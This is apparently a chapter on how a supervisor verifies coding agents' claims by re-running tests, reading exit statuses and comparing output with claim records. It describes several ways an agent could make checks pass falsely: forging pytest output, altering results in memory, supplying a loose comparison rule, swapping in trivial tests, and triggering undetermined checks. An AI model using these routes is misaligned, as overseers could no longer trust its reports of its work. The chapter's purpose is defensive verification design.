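Instead of building a clean environment, a user could ask a second agent to finish or check the work in the first agent's workspace. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents continue from such a workspace. They had agents based on three models attempt tasks from the benchmarks DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and kept the final state when an agent submitted its work as complete but the benchmark's hidden tests failed. This produced 198 states from 111 tasks.

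To recreate these states for DeepSWE, Li and colleagues applied a patch containing everything the earlier agent had left in the project, including caches, logs and build outputs. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the agent's commands and saved the whole container, because some of the work consisted of installed software or running virtual machines. Nine of the 207 states that passed human review dropped out because reconstruction failed, the environment was unusable, or the hidden tests no longer gave a valid failure.

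Five other agents then received the original request and the leftover state, with no warning that the earlier attempt had failed. Their success rates were lower than from clean starts on the same tasks, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. GPT-6-Sol solved 65.6 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks from a clean start and 33.5 per cent from the leftover state. The leftover work was often nearly complete, with the median DeepSWE state already passing 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests.

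Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to "acceptance bias", the tendency to treat existing work as a guide to what remains instead of checking it against the request. In 58.9 to 88.2 per cent of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. None of the agents discarded the earlier changes and started again from the original commit, although they could have.

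These agents were trying to finish a task, so the figures don't measure how often leftovers change the result of a re-run. The figures do suggest that a supervisor should create the clean checkout itself rather than rely on an agent to decide that one is needed.

The source of the tests also matters. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an unfinished encryption package, inspected the changes and ran the package's tests, which all passed. It submitted the work without editing a file, and eleven hidden tests failed. Li and colleagues keep the hidden tests outside the project, where neither agent can read or change them. Re-running the package's own tests in a clean environment might well have produced another pass, because they missed requirements that the hidden tests checked.

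## Reading the exit status

When pytest ends, the supervisor compares its exit status with the 0 in the claim record. The comparison can be hard to interpret because different tools can use different numbers for the same event, and one number can have several causes.

### How the number reaches the supervisor

When a child process ends, the kernel keeps a short record of how it ended until the parent, the process that started it, collects the record with a system call such as `waitpid`. The Open Group's *sys/wait.h* describes how a program reads this record under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. `WIFEXITED` is true if the child exited normally, and `WEXITSTATUS` then gives its exit status. `WIFSIGNALED` is true if a signal ended the child, and `WTERMSIG` then gives the signal's number. A signal is a numbered notice from the kernel or another process. A process can ignore signal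 15, which requests that it end, but it can't ignore signal 9, which ends it immediately.

Only the lowest eight bits of an exit value reach the parent through `waitpid`, as OpenBSD's manual explains, so 256 arrives as 0. A test script that exits with the number of failed tests would therefore appear to succeed when 256 tests fail. Schilling proposed in *Shell should not have $? == 0 for exit(256)* that shells report 1 in such cases. The maintainers of POSIX kept the old behaviour because all known shells worked that way and some programs might rely on it. They advise programmers not to use a count as an exit value unless it is certain to stay below 256.

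The supervisor should take the status from the kernel's record and never from printed text, since any code in the sandbox can print "exit status 0". Printing the status can also hide a failure by accident. For example, the agent might add `; echo "status: $?"` to the pytest command to log the status. If a test fails, `echo` prints "status: 1", but the whole command returns 0 because `echo` ran last and succeeded.

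The kernel returns each record only once, so only one part of the supervisor should collect it. *waitpid returncode*, a note on the Python-based shell xonsh, gives an example in which one piece of code collects the record of a process killed by signal 2. When Python's own process object then checks the status, it finds no record and reports 0.

Even a correctly collected exit status of 0 shows only that the process ended with that status. A test file that calls `os._exit(0)` ends pytest immediately with status 0, before pytest prints a summary. The supervisor therefore also needs the test count from the output.

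### One death, several numbers

If pytest exceeds its memory limit and the kernel kills it with signal 9, it has no exit status of its own, but most tools still report a number.

| Observer | Report |
|---|---|
| Kernel's record | Ended by signal 9 |
| Python, after starting pytest directly | -9 |
| Bash | 137 (128 + 9) |
| ksh93, another shell | 265 (256 + 9) |
| Python, after starting pytest through a shell | 137 or -9, depending on the shell |
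| GNU `timeout`, after starting pytest | 137 |

When a signal kills a command, Bash reports an exit status of 128 plus the signal number, according to GNU's *Exit Status*. Some versions of the Korn shell add 256 instead. In a comparison that GNU published, a process killed by signal 1 had status 129 in Bash and 257 in ksh93.

Python's subprocess module, which starts other programs, reports a negative number when a signal kills a program, such as -9 for signal 9. Python's *Popen.wait does not account for negative return codes* explains that a normal exit status is a single byte and can't be negative, which leaves the negative numbers free for signals. This works when Python starts the program directly, but with the option `shell=True`, Python reports the shell's own status, as Aditya points out in *clarify returncode behavior for subprocesses created with `shell=True`*. Some shells replace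 themselves with the last program they run, in which case Python still reports the negative number.

The exit status a shell reports is also ambiguous. Corderoy (2020), in *the exquisite pain of signal handling in shell scripts*, compares a process that dies from signal 15 with one that runs `exit 143`, and the shell shows 143 for both. Similarly, a test that exits with 137 would look like one that ran out of memory. The supervisor avoids this by starting pytest directly and storing the exit status and the signal in separate fields.

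### When the command doesn't start or doesn't finish

Bash returns 127 if it can't find a program and 126 if it finds a file that it can't execute. The Open Group explains that POSIX uses 127 because few programs use it for anything else, though the utilities `command` and `nohup` also return it for their own errors. If the supervisor uses Python to start pytest without a shell, Python raises an exception instead of returning either number.

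The GNU program `timeout` runs another command and sends it a signal if it exceeds a time limit. It returns 124 if the command timed out and 125 if `timeout` itself failed, according to GNU's *timeout*. A status of 124 doesn't prove that the command stopped when the limit expired. In one of the manual's examples, the command ignores the signal sent after 5 seconds and finishes normally after 20 seconds, but `timeout` still returns 124.

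The option `-k` makes `timeout` follow up with signal 9, which the command can't ignore, but the status may then be 137. The status is also 137 if something killed `timeout` itself, in which case the command may still be running.

The command's child processes are harder to stop than the command itself. The Open Group's *timeout* describes two methods. Some versions signal a process group, which is a set of related processes, but a child can avoid the signal by moving to another group. Others become the parent of any orphaned descendants so they can signal those too. A supervisor that runs pytest in a container can more easily end every process in the container at once.

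The supervisor should keep its own clock and record whether it stopped the command. It still has to decide whether the date parser caused the timeout. In the example, the contract allows one minute for tests that normally take a few seconds. If pytest used nearly a minute of processor time, the parser probably contains an endless loop, and the timeout counts as a test result. If pytest used only two seconds, it may have been waiting for a blocked connection, or the machine may have been too busy to run it. The control group's records of processor use and waiting can help separate these cases.

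Memory limits raise the same question. If the tests exceeded their own limit, signal 9 counts as a result because the parser needs more memory than the contract allows. If the whole machine ran out of memory, the kernel may have killed pytest only because it was using a lot of memory at the time. Linux counts the processes in each control group that it has killed for lack of memory, so the supervisor can check this count along with the group's record of reaching its limit.

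### When a non-zero status is the right answer

The shell treats every non-zero exit status as a failure. According to GNU's manual, this gives programs one clear way to signal success and many ways to signal different failures. But some programs also use non-zero statuses for ordinary results.

Suppose the agent claims that it removed every use of an old function and offers `grep -r parse_date_v1 src` as proof. The text-search program grep returns 0 if it finds a match, 1 if it finds none and 2 if an error occurs, so the expected status is 1. If the agent had mistyped the directory's name, grep would return 2, and a supervisor that accepted any non-zero status would confirm the claim even though grep had searched nothing.

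The diff program compares files and returns 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something goes wrong. *Reserved Exit Codes*, a table from a guide to shell scripting, lists a failed comparison of binary files as one cause of an exit status of 2.

pytest makes finer distinctions. pytest's *Exit codes* lists 1 for failed tests, 2 for an interruption by the user, 3 for an internal error, 4 for a usage error and 5 when pytest collected no tests. Collection is the stage in which pytest finds and loads the tests. Errors at this stage also end the run with 2, according to rstest's *Exit codes*, which describes another test runner with the same numbering.

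These distinctions matter when the command is supposed to show that a bug exists. Before fixing the parser, the agent might claim that the leap-year test fails on the old version. The claim record would then list status 1 and "1 failed, 11 passed" as the expected result. If the test file were missing, pytest would return 4, which is not evidence of a parser bug.

Agents sometimes put an exclamation mark in front of a command that should fail. In a POSIX shell, `! pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q` returns 0 whenever pytest returns a nonzero status, so a failed test, a missing file and an internal error all look like success. The claim record should contain the command without the exclamation mark and its exact exit status.

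### When zero hides a failure

Conversely, a command can return 0 even though the tests failed or never ran. Some causes are shell features that the agent may have used for innocent reasons.

The agent might offer `pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q | tail -n 1` to show only the last line of output. By default, a pipeline returns the status of its last command, according to The Open Group's description of the shell. Here that command is `tail`, which succeeds even if all twelve tests fail. The `pipefail` option makes the pipeline return the status of the rightmost command that failed, but it must be on before the pipeline starts. It can also produce false failures, because the first program may fail when it tries to write more after the second has stopped reading. It is simpler to run pytest alone and let the supervisor shorten the output afterwards.

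A wrapper, which is a command or script that runs another program, can also discard a failure. Adding `|| true` to a command makes it return 0 whatever happens, and programmers often do this to keep a longer script running. A Bash script that runs pytest and then prints "done" also returns 0, because Bash returns the status of the last command. In a Makefile, Make ignores errors from any line that starts with a hyphen. A Python script that calls `subprocess.run` continues after a failure unless it inspects the status or sets `check=True`, which turns a non-zero status into an error, according to Python's documentation.

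The best remedy is for the claim record to name pytest itself rather than a wrapper. If the project can only run its tests through a wrapper, the supervisor's operator can add a test that always fails and confirm that the wrapper returns a non-zero status. The operator should repeat this check whenever the wrapper changes.

A test runner can also return 0 without testing anything. If all twelve tests are limited to Windows, pytest on Linux skips them and returns 0. If pytest finds no tests, it returns 5, but its documentation mentions a plugin that can change this number. A shell loop over an empty list of test files also returns 0. With a longer list, the loop returns only the status of the last iteration, which can hide a failure in an earlier file. Checking how many tests ran catches skipped or missing tests, and a loop needs a separate claim record for each file.

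An ampersand at the end of a command runs it in the background. The shell returns status 0 immediately, without waiting for the command to finish, so the tests may fail after the supervisor has recorded a success. The `wait` command can retrieve the real status, but it is easier to reject such commands during screening.

Screening can't prevent tests from starting background processes. Suppose one test starts a web server and never stops it. pytest returns 0 while the server keeps running, and the server may still change files that the supervisor is about to read. It may also hold the output pipe open, so a supervisor that waits for the pipe to close could wait indefinitely. Once pytest has ended, the supervisor should record pytest's exit status, end every other process in the sandbox and only then read any result files. It should also record the leftover process, since a test that leaves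 a server running may interfere with the next test run on a developer's machine.

### From status to meaning

The supervisor can now sort each run into one of three groups by how it ended. An expected result matches the claim record, and a different result contradicts it. An infrastructure error means the checking machinery failed, so the run provides no evidence about the claim. The table below applies to the original date-parser record when the supervisor starts pytest directly and uses its own clock.

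| Ending | Likely cause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pytest found no failures | Expected result, if the output shows twelve passes |
| 1 | At least one test failed | Different result |
| 2 | The test file needs a library that the project doesn't declare | Different result |
| 2 | An operator interrupted the run | Infrastructure error |
| 3 | pytest had an internal error | Infrastructure error, unless code in the commit caused it |
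| 4 | The commit lacks the test file | Different result |
| 4 | The supervisor failed to copy the test file | Infrastructure error |
| 5 | The test file contains no tests that pytest recognises | Different result |
| Time limit reached | The parser is stuck in a loop | Different result |
| Time limit reached | The machine was too busy | Infrastructure error |
| Signal 9 | The tests exceeded their own memory limit | Different result |
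| Signal 9 | The whole machine ran out of memory | Infrastructure error |
| Signal 11 | Compiled code in the parser or a package crashed | Different result |
| pytest didn't start | The image lacks pytest or its file isn't executable | Infrastructure error |

Several endings appear twice because the exit status alone doesn't identify the cause. For status 2, pytest's output shows whether a file failed to load. For status 4, the supervisor can compare the files in the sandbox with those in the commit. If the supervisor can't establish the cause, it should treat the ending as an infrastructure error, because it doesn't have the evidence to blame the parser.

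The table also depends on the pytest version. The page for pytest 9.0 lists only codes 0 to 5, but the current documentation adds code 6 for a run that exceeds a maximum number of warnings. The operator should therefore review the table when the project's lockfile moves to a new version of pytest. Until then, the supervisor should report any code missing from the table as unknown, not as an ordinary test failure.

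## Comparing the output with what was claimed

If the leap-year test is skipped, pytest still exits with code 0, as it does when all twelve tests pass. The supervisor can tell these runs apart only by comparing the output with the claim record. For that comparison, the supervisor needs a rule about which differences matter, because two correct runs of the same tests rarely print exactly the same text.

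### Six kinds of comparison

The table is ordered roughly from strict to loose. Stored data comes last because it isn't part of the printed output, even though comparing it can be stricter than comparing text.

| Comparison | It's a match if | Suitable use | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Every byte, or a hash of all the bytes, is the same | A generated table of public holidays | Rejecting a file because it contains a new timestamp |
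| Normalised text | The texts agree after the supervisor removes the parts that may vary | pytest's summary line | Removing a part that matters, such as the test count |
| Required line or pattern | The output contains a given piece of text | A long build log that should include "build complete" | Missing a failure reported on another line |
| Fields of a structured report | Named fields have the expected values | Numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests | Checking only the total, which includes skipped tests |
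| Number within a tolerance | The values differ by no more than a set amount | A computed average | Accepting a real change as noise |
| State of files or a database | The stored data has the expected content | A refund or a booking | Overlooking a table that nobody thought to query |

A Python program documented in scitex-clew's *Source code for scitex_clew._rerun* (2026) re-runs a script and compares hashes to mark each output file as verified, mismatched or missing. It reports the result as unknown if the script runs out of time, and as a mismatch if the script returns a non-zero status, even if the only problem was that the checking machine lacked a library. The program also ignores directories when it pairs up files, so if a script writes `2027/dates.csv` and `2028/dates.csv`, it checks only one.

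Comparing hashes can reject good results. Suetake, Fukusato and colleagues (2023), in *A workflow reproducibility scale for automatic validation of biological interpretation results*, ran three genetic analyses twice in the same environment. In two of the analyses, the biological measurements were the same both times, but none of the nine output files was identical, because the analysis software had written timestamps and file paths into them. In the third, 20 of 25 files were identical, and the other five listed their data in a different order.

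### Doctest, an older form of the idea

Doctest, a module that comes with Python, checks the examples in a program's documentation. The date parser's documentation might include this one:

```
>>> parse_date("2028-02-29")
datetime.date(2028, 2, 29)
```

A doctest example contains a command followed by the output it should produce. Doctest runs the command and compares the actual output with the expected output. By default, the example fails if even one character differs, according to *doctest* in the Python documentation.

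If a command's output differs from what was claimed, the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. An example in the doctest documentation lists 120 as the expected result for the factorial of 6, but the code returns 720, which is correct. An agent can make the same kind of mistake by predicting "12 passed" for a file with thirteen tests that all pass.

Exact comparison works badly when output varies for harmless reasons. For example, Python doesn't guarantee the order in which it prints the elements of a set, and its default description of an object includes a memory address. Doctest therefore has options that relax the comparison, including `NORMALIZE_WHITESPACE` and `ELLIPSIS`, which already appear in *Option Flags and Directives*, from the documentation for Python 2.4.

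With `NORMALIZE_WHITESPACE`, any run of spaces and line breaks matches any other. This lets an author wrap a long line of output, but a table whose rows had run together on one line would also match.

With `ELLIPSIS`, three dots in the promised output match any text, including several lines or nothing. For example, `<DateParser object at 0x...>` matches whatever the address is. The documentation recommends keeping such patterns simple because complicated ones can match too much.

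Doctest also relaxes the comparison of error messages by default. It ignores the file paths and line numbers that Python prints before an error, and compares only the type of error and its message. Moving a function to another file changes the paths, but a different type of error usually means the function behaves differently.

### Notebooks that ran but gave different results

A Jupyter notebook stores code, explanatory text and the output from the last time someone ran the code, so anyone can re-run the code and compare the new output with the stored output. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, did this automatically for notebooks from 2,660 code repositories.

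| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Selected for re-running | 15,817 |
| Packages installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave identical results | 879 |

Most notebooks produced no new output to compare, often because a Python module or data file was missing. Of the 1,203 that ran without an error, 324 (27 per cent) gave different results. A supervisor that checked only for errors would have accepted all 324.

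Package versions probably explain many of the differences. Only one of the 324 notebooks with different results came with a file declaring its packages, while many of the notebooks with identical results had one. Samuel and Mietchen ran notebooks without such a file using a standard set of packages, whose versions may have differed from the originals. They also mention random numbers, changing data and the order of execution as possible causes. They ran the pieces of code in each notebook once, from top to bottom, but the original researcher may have run some several times or in another order.

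Samuel and Mietchen compared the results with nbdime, a tool designed for notebooks, instead of matching text. Their count of differences includes changes in the counters that show execution order, so some of the 324 notebooks with differences may have produced the same scientific results.

*Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an earlier study of notebooks on GitHub in which 24.11 per cent were reproducible and 4.03 per cent gave the original results. That study ran the code in the order the notebooks' users had run it, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Samuel and Mietchen's.

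### A rule for the date parser

Suppose pytest printed "12 passed in 0.28s" in the agent's session and prints "12 passed in 0.31s" in the supervisor's re-run. An exact comparison would reject this result because the tests took 0.03 seconds longer. The supervisor can avoid this by normalising the output, which means removing or rewriting the parts that may differ without mattering:

```
take:      the last non-empty line of pytest's output
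delete:    / in [0-9]+\.[0-9]+s$/
require:   exactly the expected output in the claim record
```

The text between the slashes is a regular expression, a text pattern, that matches the word "in" and a number of seconds at the end of the line. After the deletion, both lines read "12 passed", as predicted in the claim record. pytest formats the time differently for runs of a minute or more, but the contract's one-minute limit excludes those.

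If one test skips itself, pytest prints "11 passed, 1 skipped in 0.31s". The rule deletes the time and leaves "11 passed, 1 skipped", which doesn't match the claimed output.

A looser rule could also ignore the time:

```
require:   the output contains /[0-9]+ passed/
```

This accepts any number of passes, with any text before or after. In doctest, `... passed...` with `ELLIPSIS` switched on would be just as loose. The table shows the result each rule would give for five possible summary lines if the supervisor looked only at the output.

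| Last line in the re-run | Identical to the agent's output | Normalised | Loose pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 passed in 0.28s | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 12 passed in 0.31s | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 12 passed, 1 warning in 0.31s | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 11 passed, 1 skipped in 0.31s | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 1 failed, 11 passed in 0.31s | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The exit status would still show that a test failed, but not that one was skipped. If the skipped test is the one for 29 February, the supervisor would confirm a fix without testing it. Searching for the literal text "12 passed" would be safer, but that text also appears in "112 passed" and "12 passed, 3 skipped".

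The normalised rule may be too strict about the warning. An operator who decides in advance that warnings don't matter can add them to the deleted text. Otherwise, the rule rejects anything unexpected.

### Reports from the test runner

Test runners can also write their results in a form meant for other programs. One common format is JUnit XML, which pytest produces when given the option `--junitxml`. For the run with a skipped test, the report might include these lines:

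```
<testsuite errors="0" failures="0" skipped="1" tests="12">
  <testcase name="test_leap_day">
    <skipped message="needs time-zone data"/>
  </testcase>
```

The supervisor can require twelve tests with no errors, failures or skips. Checking only that `tests` is 12 is not enough because that number includes the skipped test. The supervisor can also look for `test_leap_day` by name. If the agent had replaced that test with a trivial one, pytest would still print "12 passed", but the name would be missing from the report.

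The claimed command doesn't include the option that generates this report, so the supervisor has to add it, choose where to save the file and record the change to the command.

Text printed by the code under test is weak evidence, since a test can print "12 passed in 0.31s" itself and end pytest early. Although pytest normally captures what tests print, code in the same process can bypass that capture.

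Doctest similarly can't distinguish an error raised by an example from printed text that looks like one. According to the Python documentation, this causes no real problems because ordinary output rarely looks like an error report. That assumption is reasonable for documentation examples, but an agent may have written its code to produce a particular output.

The XML report is harder to falsify by accident, but the tests run in the same process as pytest, so test code could change the results in memory before pytest writes the file. Restoring the tests from a trusted copy removes only part of the risk, because the agent's parser also runs in that process and could change the results too.

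A trusted runner keeps the code being tested separate from the check on its output. To test a date parser, it starts the parser in a separate process, sends it "2028-02-29" and compares the answer with the expected date. It then writes the report to a place the parser can't reach, so a parser that returns a wrong date can't change the report to call that date correct. Abkin and colleagues' verifier works on the same principle. But someone has to write the runner, and the supervisor is then no longer re-running just the command the agent offered.

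### Numbers that need a tolerance

Sometimes the claimed output is a measurement or the result of a long calculation, which can differ slightly between machines even when nothing is wrong. The Python documentation gives the example of 1000 to the power of 0.1, whose last digits can vary, and recommends printing only four decimal places.

A more general rule accepts an actual value *a* in place of an expected value *e* if

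|*a* − *e*| ≤ max(*A*, *R* × |*e*|)

where *A* is a fixed allowance and *R* is an allowance in proportion to the expected value. With *e* = 96.124991 and *R* = 0.001, the rule accepts any value within about 0.096, including 96.12. The fixed allowance is for expected values near zero, where the proportional one becomes tiny.

CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the benchmark's grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…".

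*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, explains how the grading became too strict. They ran each task by hand three times and calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95 per cent of the time. With three runs, the standard formula puts the limits about five standard deviations either side of the average. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to that number. The grader therefore allowed the least room for rounding differences in the tasks with the most stable results.

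The developers manually reviewed the answers to eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. Some of these tasks had ambiguous instructions rather than a tolerance problem. The developers also removed a ninth task, whose data was no longer online. Together, these changes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 per cent.

A tolerance can also be too wide. Suetake and colleagues' tool, Tonkaz, compares measurements such as the number of DNA or RNA fragments in a file, with a default threshold of 0.05. When a newer version of one workflow changed some of these measurements, Tonkaz accepted every change. That may be appropriate for biological data, but a 5 per cent tolerance on a suite of 400 tests would accept a run with only 380 passes, so the supervisor should compare test counts exactly.

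A single number may be the wrong thing to compare when a program uses randomness. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* lists three categories used for simulations of interacting individuals: "numerical identity", "distributional equivalence" and "relational alignment". If an agent claims that its parser is faster than the old one, relational alignment is enough. The times in the re-run may differ from the agent's, but the new parser should still be faster.

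### Stored data and the AppWorld replays

If an agent claims to have changed stored data, for example by issuing a refund, its printed output is only indirect evidence.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a replay's result depends on what is compared. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Advani also used. They reran the agent's recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld, without calling a language model.

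Under Liu and Lu's strict rule, a replay matched the original run if three things were the same: the text printed at every step, the twelve files that record changes to the databases, and AppWorld's verdict with its test counts. Before comparing the text, they normalised only line endings and leading and trailing spaces. They replayed each run twice, and both replays had to match.

They did this first with the declared random seed and then with the seed reset before every step, for a total of 284 replays.

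| What had to match | Matches with the declared seed | Matches with the seed reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the seed produced 26 more matches under the strict rule. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text, the difference fell to four matches. One run did not finish within the time limits, so its final state is unknown.

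With the declared seed, the strict rule rejected 29 runs. In 25 of them, the text differed only in the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu let these 25 replays continue, 24 reached the same database changes and verdict as the original, and the other was the run that never finished. Under the strict rule, all 41 runs with at most one login matched, compared with only one of the 30 runs with repeated logins.

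The other four rejected runs had matching text and verdicts but different data in the phone app's database, including different password-reset codes. Liu and Lu compared the stored rows directly to make sure the difference wasn't just in how AppWorld recorded the changes. They don't conclude that AppWorld's verdicts were wrong, because its tests check only what the task requires.

Comparing text alone would therefore have rejected at least 24 runs that ended in the right state and accepted four that didn't. A supervisor should compare whatever the claim is about. For a refund, that is the record in the booking database, and for the date parser it is the outcome of each test, so a different memory address in the output doesn't matter.

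Meeting the strict rule is not enough for someone who wants to continue working from a replayed state. Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two replays that both met the rule. Both printed the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators were in different states.

The result of the comparison can also depend on when the data is exported. If Liu and Lu had exported the database changes after AppWorld's grader ran, the strict matches would have fallen from 42 to 35 with the declared seed and from 68 to 58 with the reset seed. The original output was unchanged, but the grader had switched the export function to a different copy of the data. A supervisor can avoid this by copying the files and databases as soon as the command ends, before any other checking code runs.

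The study covers one old version of AppWorld and failed runs by one agent, and the four runs with different data came from just two families of similar tasks. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about other systems, but the four runs show that matching text doesn't guarantee matching data.

### Fixing the rule before the run

Almost any output can pass under some comparison rule. Liu and Lu's replays with the declared seed matched in 59, 93 or 99 per cent of cases, depending on the rule. Suetake and colleagues ran one workflow with part of its input missing, and seven files fell outside the threshold of 0.05. They point out that under a threshold of 0.5 the workflow would count as functioning as expected. Both thresholds can be reasonable for different purposes, but anyone who chooses between them after seeing the results can decide whether the output passes.

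Likewise, an operator who already believes in the date parser fix may see "11 passed, 1 skipped" and decide that the skipped test is harmless. The acceptance contract should therefore include the comparison rule along with the command. The agent can supply the expected output, but it shouldn't supply the rule, because it could write one that only requires the word "passed".

The operator can test the rule beforehand on sample outputs that it should accept or reject. The samples should include an empty output. The CORE-Bench post mentions that TauBench, another agent benchmark, once counted empty responses as successful.

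A grading rule can still turn out to be wrong, as CORE-Bench's did. Its developers corrected the grading after seeing the answers, but they checked each affected answer by hand and disclosed the change. They also acknowledge that such corrections make scores harder to compare over time.

When a normalisation rule is corrected, the supervisor's operator can give the new rule a version number and apply it to earlier runs, including those that passed. The supervisor has to keep the raw output for this, because the normalised text lacks what the old rule deleted.

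## Repeated runs and the verdict

The supervisor can issue its verdict after reading the exit status and comparing the output. "Confirmed" means the command ran properly and gave the result in the claim record. "Refuted" means it ran properly but gave a different result. "Undetermined" means the supervisor has no result that counts as evidence either way.

### The rule for each verdict

The supervisor works down this table and stops at the first row that applies.

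| Stage | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The supervisor may not run the command | Undetermined |
| Clean environment | The machinery fails, for example because an image won't download | Undetermined |
| Run | An infrastructure error occurs, or the supervisor can't establish why the run ended | Undetermined |
| Exit status | The command ends in a way that contradicts the claim | Refuted |
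| Output | The output doesn't match under the agreed comparison rule | Refuted |
| Output | The status and the output both match | Confirmed |

The order matters because a broken machine can produce the same exit status as a broken parser. If the disk is full, tests that write files fail and pytest exits with 1, so a supervisor that checked only the status would attribute the failure to the agent's work.

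A record can be refuted even when the work is sound, for example because the agent miscounted the tests. The supervisor should return the actual status and output with the verdict, so that the agent can correct the record instead of changing working code.

### Why "undetermined" is neither a pass nor a failure

If undetermined claims passed, an agent could easily pass the check by breaking it. For example, it could offer a command that screening always refuses, and nobody would catch a false claim. Unchecked claims can also pass without bad intent, as when ai-dispatch prints PASS for a project it doesn't recognise.

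Counting undetermined claims as failures does a different kind of harm, because it can penalize correct code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a set of programming tasks for agents, including one whose container image lacked SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware store for cryptographic keys. The test runner skipped a test that needed SoftHSM, and the grader scored the skipped test as a failure, whatever the agent had written. An agent that gets such a verdict may start rewriting correct code. If the verdicts also serve as rewards in training, an agent that solved the task gets the same reward as one that failed. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about graders that lack a package the solution needs.

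An undetermined claim therefore stays open. It blocks the merge but isn't added to the agent's record of false claims. The supervisor can rerun the command once the machinery works, the agent can offer another command, or a person can decide.

Undetermined claims also make an agent's error rate uncertain. If checks confirm 80 of 100 claims, refute 10 and leave 10 undetermined, working checks would have refuted between 10 and 20 per cent of the claims. Leaving out the undetermined claims would hide that range. Ding and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether grading without a network rejects patches (sets of code changes) that a benchmark had accepted. None of the 281 patches they could evaluate lost its pass. They couldn't reproduce the original pass for another 11, and counting those as losses raised the weighted loss rate to 3.9 per cent.

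### Tying the verdict to one version

A verdict needs a record of exactly what the supervisor checked:

```
verdict:      confirmed
commit:       full hash beginning 4e1c9a7
command:      pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q
image:        SHA-256 digest
packages:     hash of requirements.lock
tests:        hash of the maintainers' copy
comparison:   summary-line rule, version 1
host:         machine and kernel version
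run:          1 of 1
output:       hash of the stored raw output
```

Any later edit voids the verdict, even a change to a comment. Otherwise someone would have to judge which edits are harmless, and rerunning the date tests takes only a few seconds.

Merging can create a new version of the code without anyone editing a file. If colleagues have changed the main code since the agent started, the merged commit combines their work with the fix, and nobody has tested the combination. The supervisor should rerun the tests on the merged commit before release. Jarmak includes the version of the repository that the change applies to in her acceptance record.

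The code that ran also has to match the recorded commit. Python keeps compiled copies of source files and normally reuses a copy if the source file's size and modification time haven't changed. Dan and colleagues found that when an agent set its changes aside with `git stash` and then restored them, an old compiled copy could still look current, so the grader imported and tested the original code. Their grader now deletes compiled copies first. A fresh checkout into an empty directory also avoids the problem.

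The record should include the environment because a change in the environment alone can change the result. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding-agent patches and later repeated them with rebuilt container images. The patches were the same, but the majority result of three runs changed in 16 cases (0.83 per cent). This is a reason to check again after rebuilding an image, but because they didn't isolate the causes, the figure can't be used to estimate how often a rebuild breaks something.

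### Fixed comparison, variable command

A comparison is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same answer. The supervisor can guarantee this for its own comparison because the inputs are a stored output, a claim record and a numbered rule. Anyone who has all three can repeat the comparison later and get the same answer.

Often the command can't be given such a guarantee. A test that checks whether `parse_date("today")` equals `datetime.date.today()` fails if midnight falls between the two calls. Random numbers, threads and remote servers can also make results vary between runs. A normalisation rule can remove harmless variation, such as the login tokens in the AppWorld replays, but it shouldn't hide the fact that a test passed on one run and failed on the next.

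Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when the code hasn't changed. The fault may be in the test, the machine or the code under test, and mixed results alone don't show which.

### How common flaky results are

Besides Ding and colleagues' work on coding agents, several recent studies have measured inconsistent results across repeated runs in ordinary software. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the tests 10,000 times on each of 23 releases of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, examined automatic builds that developers had rerun on unchanged code in Java projects. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) reports intermittent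 test failures during energy measurements.

| Study | What the study counted | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Evaluations of agents' patches, over three runs with four processors | 2 of 1,929 (0.1%) |
| Kim and colleagues | Tests in a release, over 10,000 runs | 0 to 0.17% |
| *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* | Commits, over repeated runs of their tests | 7 of 2,162 (0.32%) |
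| Ge and Zhang | Builds that a developer chose to rerun | 35,634 of 52,610 (67.7%) |

The last figure is high because developers mostly rerun builds they already doubt. Flaky builds make up at least about 0.7 per cent of all 4.9 million builds in the data, and the true share could be higher because nobody reran most of the others. Ding and colleagues' two unstable evaluations both came from one task, and limiting the tests to a quarter of a processor changed the majority result only for those two. That is reassuring about their benchmark, but the archive came from a single agent system.

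Tests written by agents may be flaky more often than tests written by people. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a program that reads test code without running it flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky at an average rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for people's tests, though a flag doesn't confirm that a test is flaky. Agents more often used functions with unpredictable results and more often read or wrote files.

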